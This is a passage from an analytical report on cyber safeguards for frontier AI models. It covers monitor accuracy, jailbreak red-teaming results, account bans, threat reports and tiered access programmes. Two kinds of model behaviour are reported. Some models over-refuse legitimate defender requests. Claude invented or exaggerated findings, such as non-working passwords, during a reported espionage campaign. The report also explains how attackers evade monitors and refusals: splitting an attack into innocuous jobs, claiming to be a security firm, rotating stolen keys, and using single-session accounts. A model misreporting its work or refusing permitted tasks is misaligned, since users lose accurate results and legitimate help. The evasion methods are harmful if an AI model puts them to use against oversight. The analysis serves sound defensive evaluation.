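A user who persuades the model to help still has to get the request and the answer past OpenAI's two-tier monitor, in which a fast classifier sends cybersecurity conversations to a slower reasoning model. A classifier usually produces a score, and the developer chooses the cutoff at which it acts. A lower cutoff catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Anthropic calls the extra requests it blocks as a precaution a "safety margin", and made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block all prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and all high-risk dual use, such as exploit development. They also block a large share of lower-risk work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems.

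OpenAI has to train and tune its activation classifiers separately for each model, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The classifiers read activations, the numbers a model computes as it writes, which differ from one model to the next. It is hard to judge how much the classifiers help in practice because OpenAI published recall only for the whole monitor.

### What the monitors catch

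Recall is the share of harmful cases that a monitor catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Model and content checked | Part of the monitor tested | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, users' prompts | Reasoning model | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, model's answers | Reasoning model | 88.8% | 24.1% |
| GPT-5.6, users' prompts | Whole monitor | 74.9% | – |
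| GPT-5.6, model's answers | Whole monitor | 79.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6, overall | Whole monitor | 80.6% | – |

The reasoning model that monitored GPT-5.3-Codex missed 22% of harmful prompts and 11% of harmful answers, and about three in four of the answers it flagged were false alarms. OpenAI chose hard cases for the test, some on the border between high-risk and low-risk dual use, so the monitor probably missed a smaller share of everyday misuse.

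Precision, the share of a monitor's flags that are correct, could be better or worse in real use because it depends on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose one cyber conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 88.8% of those but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million conversations, it would catch 888 harmful ones and wrongly flag 9,990 others, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

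OpenAI tested the GPT-5.6 monitor on a different set of cases and measured both stages together, so the lower recall doesn't show that the monitor got worse. OpenAI judged that the reasoning model performed about as well as it had for GPT-5.5. Adding the prompt check to the answer check caught few additional harmful cases. Overall recall was 80.6%, less than one percentage point better than checking answers alone. If the two checks' misses were independent, only about 5% of harmful cases would escape both (25.1% of 20.2%), and overall recall would be about 95%. Assuming the three figures cover the same conversations, nearly everything that got past the answer check had also got past the prompt check.

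The same system reached 94.8% recall on biology. Cyber is probably harder because attackers' requests look so much like defenders'.

### Expert attacks on GPT-5.3-Codex

In the red-team campaign to find universal jailbreaks, a jailbreak counted as complete if it worked on all six harmful requests that OpenAI supplied. Red-teamers spent 1,375 hours and made 21 submissions. Six were complete, and another 14 worked on at least four of the requests. In the campaign to find single exchanges that the monitor had missed, red-teamers spent 2,151 hours and submitted 279 reports, of which experts confirmed 132.

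OpenAI concluded that the monitor still needed hardening but that bypassing it took a lot of effort. The first campaign averaged 229 hours for each complete jailbreak, though that average covers groups with very different levels of skill. OpenAI observed anecdotally that the more skilled groups found universal jailbreaks faster, while less skilled groups spent longer and reported none.

The AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.3-Codex with the monitor attached and took about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak scored 0.778 at pass@200 on harmful requests from OpenAI, meaning that it worked on 77.8% of them within 200 attempts each. (The match with the monitor's 77.8% recall on prompts is a coincidence.) If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 0.75% chance would produce that score. The true average success rate per attempt was at least that high,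 and could have been much higher if some requests worked almost every time. An attacker would set off many alarms before succeeding in the first case, but might set off very few in the second.

The red-teamers attacked models from the GPT-5.2 family, and OpenAI changed the monitor's configuration several times during the campaigns. OpenAI thought newer versions of the model would probably not change the results much.

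### GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

The institute found a stronger jailbreak for GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports that it took six hours of expert work and drew out prohibited content on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided, including in tasks where the model acted over many turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify whether the final set-up worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem.

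OpenAI did report that the final set-up blocked every confirmed high-severity jailbreak from its other outside red-teamers. But OpenAI had already seen these attacks, so the result doesn't show whether the set-up would block new ones.

OpenAI searched automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol, using computing equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. It then tested the best attack on CyberGym, a benchmark of known flaws in real software. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, against 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the attack barely reduced its skill. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, that figure fell to zero.

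Over the same period, the AI Security Institute tested the safeguards in several rounds, and OpenAI improved them between rounds. The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks such as finding flaws and developing exploits, and they appeared to leave the model's skills intact. OpenAI worked to fix these jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

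Unlike a criminal, the institute could read the exact policy and the monitor's reasoning, and see how the classifiers labelled each attempt. An outsider would probably need longer, though nobody has published how much longer. Still, the repairs did not generalise well enough to stop a skilled team that kept trying.

### Astra's refusals

OpenAI's best evidence of progress comes from testing the model alone, with the other safeguards switched off. It assembled a fixed set of adversarial prompts, written by attacker models, and counted how often each model refused to give unsafe help. OpenAI announced before the launch that Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The 95% confidence intervals (88.4–94.4% and 53.9–64.1%) are too far apart for chance to explain the difference.

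The choice of prompts explains some of the improvement. OpenAI points out that the attackers had targeted earlier models, so those models' low scores are unsurprising. Astra had also trained on attacks from some of the same attacker models. To check whether the improvement extended to unfamiliar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that had contributed nothing to the training data, but it published only the combined score. In a second test, OpenAI used attackers that were all unlike those used in training and could adapt over several turns. Astra again did better than earlier models, so it is unlikely that it had only learned to recognise particular prompts.

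Cyber was still Astra's weakest of the five categories. It refused between 94.7% and 98.3% of the prompts about biology and violence. A model can also reach a high refusal rate by refusing too much. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, refused 87.5% of the cyber prompts, while the stronger GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8%. OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

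### What counted as a jailbreak of Astra

OpenAI also attacked Astra together with its safeguards. One part of the automated search used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. This can't be compared with the 700,000 for GPT-5.6, because the Astra figure counts only the computing done by the model under attack, not by the models that wrote the attacks. Earlier jailbreaks and systematic variations on them produced no successful exploits on ExploitBench, but the search for new methods found jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI added protections against these and kept testing.

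Four private red-teaming organisations then reported no qualifying jailbreak. To qualify, a jailbreak had to get the model to do a meaningful amount of what OpenAI's policies should have blocked, while leaving it able to do the work. Testers screened candidates on a small part of ExploitBench, then used the full benchmark to measure how much skill the model had lost and how severe the jailbreak was.

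These criteria make "none found" a narrower result than it sounds. A method that got the model to produce prohibited text but made its work worse might not count, though it could have counted in the GPT-5.3-Codex campaign, which graded only whether the content broke the rules. OpenAI doesn't state how much skill a jailbroken model had to keep, or how many hours the four teams spent.

The teams did have useful inside information, including feedback on which stage had blocked each attempt, but OpenAI's own search found working jailbreaks that the teams missed, perhaps because OpenAI's testers could also see Astra's reasoning. Astra's system card includes no jailbreak tests by the AI Security Institute, which had broken the safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

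### From one attempt to twenty

A refusal rate of 91.5% means that 8.5% of the adversarial prompts succeeded. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915²⁰). On average, the first success would take about 12 attempts against Astra and two or three against GPT-5.6 Sol.

The published rate doesn't support that calculation without further assumptions. The 8.5% is an average over prompts that OpenAI chose for their difficulty, so ordinary attackers might succeed less often, but those who studied Astra specifically might have more success.

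Attempts are not independent either. If 8.5% of prompts always work and the others never do, an attacker who picks one at random and repeats it 20 times still has only an 8.5% chance of success. A more careful attacker learns from each failure, so their chance rises with each attempt, and once they have a reusable jailbreak, most later requests may succeed on the first try. OpenAI's multi-turn test partly addresses this by giving attackers several attempts and counting the model as successful only if it withstands all of them.

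The other layers were also switched off. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6's monitor had a catch rate of 80.6% on a different test. If a monitor caught the same share of the prompts that got past Astra's refusals, each attempt would have about a 1.6% chance of success. Twenty attempts would then have a 28% chance of at least one success, if the monitor's misses were independent of the model's. The GPT-5.6 monitor results suggest that such misses can overlap heavily. However, OpenAI may restrict the account before an attacker makes 20 attempts.

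One success may not be enough to do much damage. OpenAI argues that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that the effort required grows exponentially if the attacker needs a new jailbreak at every turn. This argument holds if a single refusal ends the attempt. At a success rate of 8.5% per turn, the chance of three successes in a row is 0.06%. But if the attacker can go back and retry each turn, the effort grows only in proportion to the number of turns, and 50 turns would take about 590 attempts. That would still take a lot of effort and leave a conspicuous trail, but it is feasible for someone who automates the work.

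### Anthropic's Fable models

In Anthropic's internal test of Fable 5, automated attackers had up to 400 turns per attack and could retry from an earlier point after a block. The attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, according to SC Media. The 5.4% is not directly comparable with Astra's 8.5%, because it already includes retries and the attackers faced Fable 5's classifiers as well as its refusals. Anthropic called the tasks mostly simple and unrepresentative of real cyber work. On more complex and realistic tasks, it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak of the production system.

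A public bug bounty for Fable 5 produced about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of effort. Participants found no universal jailbreak and two that worked only on particular tasks. The attempts averaged 36 seconds each, so most must have been quick or automated, and the hours are a better measure of effort. OpenAI's campaign took 1,375 hours and produced six universal jailbreaks. If the two groups were similarly skilled, this would be decent evidence that Fable 5 was harder to break than the system OpenAI tested in early 2026.

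However, Fable 5 was suspended for 19 days over a jailbreak before Anthropic redeployed it on 1 July, according to the news aggregator ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026). The suspension would have started about three days after release. This suggests that a clean bug bounty result can guarantee little once everyone can try to break the model, though it doesn't refute the result itself, which measured how hard certain people found it to do so.

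After the redeployment, Anthropic proposed a scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The level depends on how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find the jailbreak. Reviewers can raise the level but not lower it. A shared scale would help because "jailbreak" currently covers everything from one forbidden paragraph to a fully usable hacking agent.

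The scale makes sense as a measure of risk, but it complicates tracking progress because the number of severe jailbreaks can fall when public tools improve, even if the safeguards don't change. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would score zero.

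For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. If "critical" means CJS-4, there may still be jailbreaks one severity level lower. Anthropic widened the safety margin again because the model was more capable, yet reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. More accurate classifiers could explain the drop. But Anthropic defines a false positive as a block it did not intend, so the figure may leave out harmless requests that it blocks on purpose.

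### Has robustness improved?

The most reliable comparisons test two models against the same attacks. In these tests, refusals improved a great deal from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, and Fable 5's safeguards were far harder to beat than Opus 4.8's. Refusals had barely changed from GPT-5.5 (57%) to GPT-5.6 Sol (59%), so Astra's gain came in one generation rather than through a steady trend.

The evidence on monitors is weaker. OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. Without precision figures, readers can't tell how much of the increase came from recognising misuse better and how much from blocking more activity overall.

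Tests of complete systems differ too much in design to put on one scale:

| Test | Attackers' advantages | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, red-team campaign | 1,375 hours | Prohibited content on all six requests | 6 universal jailbreaks |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, AI Security Institute | About 10 hours, 200 tries per request | Prohibited content | 77.8% of requests |
| GPT-5.5, AI Security Institute | 6 hours | Prohibited content, including in long tasks | Every request |
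| GPT-5.6 Sol, AI Security Institute | Several rounds, extensive inside information | Universal jailbreak | Found in every round |
| Astra, four private teams | Some inside information | Prohibited help with skill largely intact | None found |
| Fable 5, public bug bounty | About 1,000 hours | Universal jailbreak | None found |

The institute's three tests are the closest thing to a consistent series, and its times show no sign that OpenAI's safeguards improved between February and July. The safeguards may still have improved, since the testers had gained experience with them and inside information on GPT-5.6 Sol may have hidden an increase in difficulty for outsiders.

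The two most encouraging results, for Astra and Fable 5, come from other testers, so they don't show whether the institute would also have failed. Both results could reflect much stronger protection, but the Astra result could also reflect a narrower definition of a jailbreak. Neither test involved a team with a record of breaking the developer's earlier systems within hours.

The chance that an attacker gets the model's help (p in the formula from the first section) has therefore probably fallen a lot for someone who tries a few known jailbreaks and gives up. The published results don't support any particular value of p for a skilled team willing to spend a week, and until at least July 2026 the safer assumption was that such a team would get the model's help.

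## What does tracking and banning accounts add?

An attacker who gets past a model's refusals and its monitor is still using an account, which the developer can close. Tracking and banning accounts is the safeguard most likely to help against a skilled team that already has a working jailbreak, because it can still work after the model has given a harmful answer.

### From a flag to a ban

For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI starts reviewing an account when the misuse monitor flags a session. Software then analyses the account in more depth, and in some high-risk cases a person reviews it too. They assess how much real-world harm the activity could cause and what the user seems to intend. Flags accumulate as strikes, and expert reviewers handle the cases that escalate.

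OpenAI's mildest response is a warning. It can also send an account's risky requests to a weaker model (GPT-5.2 when GPT-5.3-Codex launched) or, with Astra, switch on the stricter refusals described earlier. In more worrying cases, it suspends or bans the account. The thresholds vary by product, and OpenAI doesn't publish them.

Banning accounts is more complicated for business customers, because a company that builds a product on OpenAI's API, the interface through which other software calls the model, may have thousands of people behind one account. The company can attach a safety identifier to its requests, a code that distinguishes each end user. According to *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI's guide for these customers, OpenAI may then cut off one suspicious user, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, it may cut off the whole organisation. Customers who think OpenAI has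 made a mistake can appeal instead of waiting out a seven-day restriction. A product that accepts any new email address will give a banned user a new identifier, so the identifiers' effectiveness depends on the customer's own sign-up checks.

Some customers have an agreement under which OpenAI keeps none of their data. For them, OpenAI adds checks that can stop individual requests, perhaps because it has no stored conversations to review.

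OpenAI calls account enforcement "a relatively coarse-grained tool". In *Cyber Safety*, its guide for Codex users, OpenAI said it planned to replace account-level checks with request-level ones in most cases. That would be fairer to a developer who is flagged once. But if OpenAI stopped tracking flagged requests by account altogether, it would lose the main benefit of account enforcement.

### What a history reveals

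Tracking accounts lets a developer judge users by a pattern of requests. A single request to scan a network is weak evidence of bad intent, but an innocent explanation is unlikely if the same account scans thirty unrelated organisations in a week and then starts testing passwords. Investigators also have more time than a monitor that blocks answers, which has to decide within seconds. They can spend hours on an account and can still ban it after a jailbreak has worked.

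The attacker, meanwhile, has to avoid every flag. Suppose a jailbreak reduces the share of harmful requests that the monitor flags to 5%. If the monitor's misses are independent, an attacker who makes 100 requests still has a 99.4% chance of being flagged at least once. But the misses may not be independent, since a disguise that works once will often work again. A single flag is also of little use by itself.

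### A base-rate example

The monitor in the earlier precision example catches 88.8% of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones. If attacks were ten times rarer than in that example, with 100 malicious sessions among the million cyber sessions a developer handles each week, the monitor would flag about 89 malicious sessions and 10,000 innocent ones.

Reviewing every flagged session at ten minutes each would take about 1,680 hours, or 42 people working full time. If the developer hires fewer reviewers, unreviewed flags build up while the attacks continue. Each reviewer would also dismiss about 113 innocent sessions for every malicious one, and someone who has dismissed a hundred in a row may well dismiss a malicious one by mistake.

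Counting flagged sessions per account helps a great deal. Suppose the sessions come from 50,000 accounts with 20 sessions each, and five of those accounts belong to attackers. The developer reviews an account only after three flagged sessions. An honest user has about a 0.1% chance of reaching three by accident, so reviewers see about 50 honest accounts along with all five attacker accounts.

False alarms fall mostly on security professionals, because their work looks like an attack. The calculation above instead assumes that false alarms are random and spread evenly over all users. If 500 of the accounts belong to professionals and the monitor flags 30% of their sessions, about 480 of those professionals will reach three strikes every week.

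| What reviewers see | Malicious | Innocent | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flagged session | 89 sessions | 10,000 sessions | 0.9% |
| Accounts with three flags, false alarms spread evenly | 5 accounts | 50 accounts | 9% |
| Accounts with three flags, 500 security professionals | 5 accounts | 530 accounts | 0.9% |

The workload in the last row is still much smaller than in the first, but the share of real cases is back to what it was in the first row. An attacker whose jailbreak cut the monitor's recall to 30% would collect flags at the same rate as the professionals, so counting strikes could not distinguish them. A reviewer would have to find out whether the user had permission to attack the target, which is often unclear from the conversation. This is a major reason developers check the identities of security professionals in advance.

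### Harm before the ban

Enforcement takes days or weeks, but some attacks now take hours. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives several examples from operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. They also attacked other organisations for roughly three weeks using one victim's stolen API key, a code that lets software call the model at the owner's expense.

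Judging an account by its history works poorly when the attacker is using a stolen API key, because the history is that of the honest owner. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, using software that rotated between them so that the attacks blended in with the owners' normal traffic. The developer can revoke a stolen key, but that also cuts off the victim, and the attacker switches to another key.

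### New identities and split-up campaigns

Banned users also come back. The clearest evidence comes from distillation, in which a company trains its own model on a better model's answers. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba, and the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to a single distillation campaign, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026). Hackers need far fewer accounts, so replacing banned ones should be cheaper and harder to notice.

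An attacker who can open accounts this easily can also avoid building up a history on any of them. Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors exploiting ChatGPT* describes a malware campaign, ScopeCreep, in which Russian-speaking attackers opened ChatGPT accounts with temporary email addresses, used each for a single session, and made one small improvement to their code each time. In the example above, 100 malicious sessions from 100 new accounts would produce no account with three strikes. OpenAI still caught the ScopeCreep group. Developers can link accounts through payment details, network addresses or similar behaviour, and Anthropic tries to attribute suspicious accounts to one organisation so that it can ban them together.

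Linking the pieces of an attack is much harder when they are spread across companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reported that the company was increasingly finding attackers who seemed to use several AI models, and its February 2026 report of the same title made a similar point. Someone could find a flaw with one company's model and write the exploit with another's, and each company would see only half of the work, which could pass for legitimate research. If every step also counts as low-risk dual use, neither company records a strike. Sharing intelligence between developers helps only once one of them has become suspicious.

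### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes the best-known case of account enforcement against a serious attacker. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

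People chose the targets, and the group's software split each attack into small technical jobs for several copies of Claude. These copies scanned networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the exploit. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

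Claude's refusals failed because the operators said they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and because the campaign was split into jobs that each looked harmless in isolation. Three months later, OpenAI called this kind of campaign "under-studied".

Anthropic detected the group in mid-September because of its sustained activity, which at its peak reached thousands of requests, several per second. It then spent ten days working out the campaign's extent, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long the group operated before anyone noticed.

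The case is decent evidence that enforcement can catch misuse that refusals miss, but the attacker was conspicuous. A group that ran the same jobs at a tenth of the speed, through ten times as many accounts, would have given a much weaker signal.

Some security researchers were sceptical of Anthropic's report of the attack. They complained that it included no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as server addresses, that defenders could have used to search their own networks and outsiders could have used to check the story. Sceptics also questioned how autonomous the attack had been, and noted that a frightening story about Claude's abilities could serve Anthropic's interests.

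Anthropic's own description gives some support to the doubts about autonomy. It calls the attack "largely executed without human intervention at scale", yet people approved the move to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. The attackers mostly used ordinary open-source tools. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic based its 80 to 90% estimate on the pace and pattern of requests but doesn't explain how it counted. This gives little reason to doubt that the campaign happened, but the details depend on Anthropic's word.

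### The threat reports of 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report is easier to check because it lists indicators for several cases, and Microsoft had independently described part of one case in July. The report's main intrusion cases show how much some attackers achieved before Anthropic stopped them.

| Attacker, as Anthropic describes them | Reported scale | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking espionage group | More than 20 organisations targeted | Email taken from at least eight organisations |
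| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Several companies breached, including software suppliers | Data from thousands of the suppliers' customers |
| Chinese-speaking team, including two undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted | Student and citizen records; more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month |
| French-speaking hacktivist, working alone | 42 organisations targeted | Internal access to at least 14 |

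Anthropic writes that it "disrupted" each operation, but that doesn't mean it prevented the harm. The attackers used familiar methods, such as stealing passwords, phishing and exploiting unpatched systems, and AI mainly supplied labour. For instance, the Russian-speaking group had agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer detected it.

In these cyber cases, the attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, and credits their safeguards. The safeguards may be the reason, but Fable had been public for only about two of the nine months covered, and a successful jailbreak might also have hidden any misuse.

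One episode does suggest that the safeguards deter people. Researchers at the Chinese company Zhipu tried to distil Fable's cyber skills but gave up. They continued with Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Guru, Moix and Klein of Anthropic examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100. The share at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though they concede that better detection may have contributed. They also chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the sample is a poor guide to misuse in general.

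Their results are more useful for deciding which signals to track. Most accounts used Claude to prepare attacks, and 560 of them developed malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement (spreading from one compromised machine to others on the same network), and those accounts had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. The comparison is partly circular, since the score includes how much the model contributed to the harm. The group GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100 while using 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. A strike system that counted suspicious techniques would not have singled out the group, which was different because it had software that linked the steps together.

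OpenAI's 2026 reports offer less evidence about intrusions. The June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, concerns covert propaganda. So does the October report, which Antoniuk (2026) summarises in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, so this focus doesn't show that few people use its models for hacking.

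Google's most important case apparently didn't involve its own accounts. In May 2026 its threat intelligence group identified what it believed was the first zero-day exploit that attackers had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source administration tool. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals planned to use it on a mass scale but probably made errors that interfered with the plan. Google told the software's maker, which issued a fix. According to beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, Google doesn't believe the attackers used its Gemini model, so monitoring Gemini accounts would not have revealed them.

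By September, Google was warning that criminals and state-backed groups were increasingly using AI to automate and expand their attacks (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*).

### What detected cases and outcome data can show

A developer reports only the cases it detects and chooses to publish, so 50 reported cases could come from 100 real ones or from 5,000. If the count doubles the next year, misuse may have doubled, or the developer may have built a better classifier. The missing cases also differ from the reported ones, because patient attackers who use many accounts and stay within permitted requests are the hardest to find. Anthropic identified one Russian propaganda operation only after a tip from outside investigators, which shows that its own detection misses some long-running users.

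Measuring damage in the outside world avoids part of this problem, since a victim may notice an attack whichever model the attacker used. One possible measure is the share of publicly recorded software flaws that attackers exploit. In a hypothetical example, that share stays at 1% while the number of flaws recorded each year doubles from 50,000 to 100,000.

A stable share would count against the worst predictions, in which attackers with AI exploit a rapidly growing proportion of the flaws that researchers disclose. But attackers in the example would still have exploited 1,000 flaws instead of 500. They would also have had little time to exploit the newest flaws, and a zero-day that a spy agency used quietly might never enter the count.

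Such a figure also couldn't isolate the effect of account enforcement. It would combine attackers who used a monitored model with those who used an unmonitored one or no AI, and it would count each flaw once, no matter how many companies attackers used it against.

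## What does restricting access add?

A developer bans users after seeing something suspicious, but restricts access in advance by choosing who may get the strongest cyber help and giving everyone else less or none. Developers and the US government tried several versions of restricted access in 2026, and these support different claims.

| Form | Example | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Trusted Access for Cyber, February | OpenAI can trace users who want dual-use help, so few attackers will ask |
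| Vetted tiers | Daybreak Blue and Red, August | The people who get help with exploits are doing authorised work |
| Selected partners only | Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, April | Hardly anyone who would attack can reach the model, and defenders get it first |
| One model in two forms | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, June | The public version blocks dangerous cyber work, and only vetted partners get the other |
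| Customers approved by the government | GPT-5.6 Sol, June and July | Officials have time to test the model before attackers can use it |

### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity online, and a company could ask its OpenAI representative to admit a team. Researchers who wanted more capable or more permissive models could express interest in an invitation-only programme. OpenAI still prohibited trusted users from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and running destructive or unauthorised tests, according to its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). The company also committed $10 million in credits for defensive work.

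At first the programme was largely a way to correct false alarms. Users whose requests OpenAI had rerouted to a weaker model could join to regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI hoped that very few people would need to. But by August, many defenders were running into high refusal rates across frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

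By then Trusted Access had become part of Daybreak, a larger programme that also included a specialist model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, and tools for finding and patching flaws, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. On 10 August OpenAI divided access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general-purpose models with fewer blocks on cyber requests, for work such as code review, malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red adds the specialist models, for exploit development and penetration testing (simulated attacks that the target has agreed to).

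The checks also became stricter. By November, OpenAI required individual applicants to be adults with a paid plan, a verified identity and a hardware security key (a physical device without which a stolen password is useless). Organisations may have to describe their security expertise and planned work. Individuals can't apply for Red. GPT-6 Cyber, the most capable specialist model, requires separate approval, and API customers can use it only from approved network addresses, which should make a stolen API key much less useful.

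Approved users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell their access or build it into products for customers. OpenAI can check a passport and a hardware key fairly reliably, but checking whether a user has permission to attack a particular server is much harder. The permission requirement therefore depends mostly on the user's word and on later monitoring.

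### What a trusted user can get

OpenAI measured how often its models completed various kinds of cyber tasks with and without Daybreak Blue. Proof-of-concept exploits show that an attacker could use a flaw, and defenders write them to decide which flaws to fix first.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, default | GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | Astra, default | Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding, analysing and patching flaws | – | 100% | – | 100% |
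| Creating proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks (red-teaming) | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| Advanced cyber requests | 1.5% | 2.0% | – | 3.5% |

OpenAI presents the 3.5% as evidence that Blue allows defensive work without allowing everything else. It says the last row covers "arbitrary cyber requests", but its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the same test as a set of advanced requests, such as developing exploit chains, bypassing authentication and gaining higher privileges. The low figure therefore shows that Blue still blocks the riskiest requests. The 92% still matters, because a working exploit is often the hardest part of an attack to obtain, and an attacker can adapt one that a defender would use only as proof of a vulnerability.

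The 92% also doesn't measure what Blue users could do with Astra. OpenAI released the model with its full cyber safeguards on, and in November it still offered reduced refusals on Astra only to Red customers. The same was true of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, the other general models that OpenAI rates Critical, while Blue users could get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it rates High. OpenAI seems to require more vetting for more dangerous models, which is sensible, though it said it was working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to Blue.

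Red removes most of the remaining refusals. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of the advanced requests, compared with 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, whose refusals security researchers had complained about. In one example, OpenAI asked for a tool that bypasses the prompts protecting passwords on a Mac and decrypts the Chrome browser's cookies. GPT-5.6-Cyber supplied it, and the other three configurations refused. OpenAI's policy in February was to refuse credential theft on other people's systems, even for trusted users. Supplying the tool may be consistent with that policy, but the model has no way to check whose computer the tool will run on.

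The specialist model also wasn't consistently more skilled than the general one. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better at exploiting known flaws on ExploitGym, but GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did better on ExploitBench at the standard limit of 300 turns. Much of the benefit of Red access therefore comes from fewer refusals, and somebody who jailbroke GPT-5.6 Sol would get a good part of that benefit without applying for access.

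### Glasswing, and one model in two forms

Anthropic started with a much smaller group. When it withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April, it gave the model to the launch partners of Project Glasswing and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people.

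Anthropic also ran a Cyber Verification Program, which let security professionals use its public models without certain cyber safeguards. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged this program with Glasswing in October, creating three tiers of access. The result looks much like OpenAI's Daybreak, although Anthropic started by withholding a model from almost everyone, while OpenAI started by verifying existing users.

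Between those two steps, Anthropic released one model as both Fable 5, with the cyber blocks described earlier, and Mythos 5, without them. Its system card, *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, covers both. Selected Glasswing partners were the first Mythos 5 users, as *Behold Mythos!* explains. Anthropic repeated the arrangement in September with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which it calls two configurations of one model.

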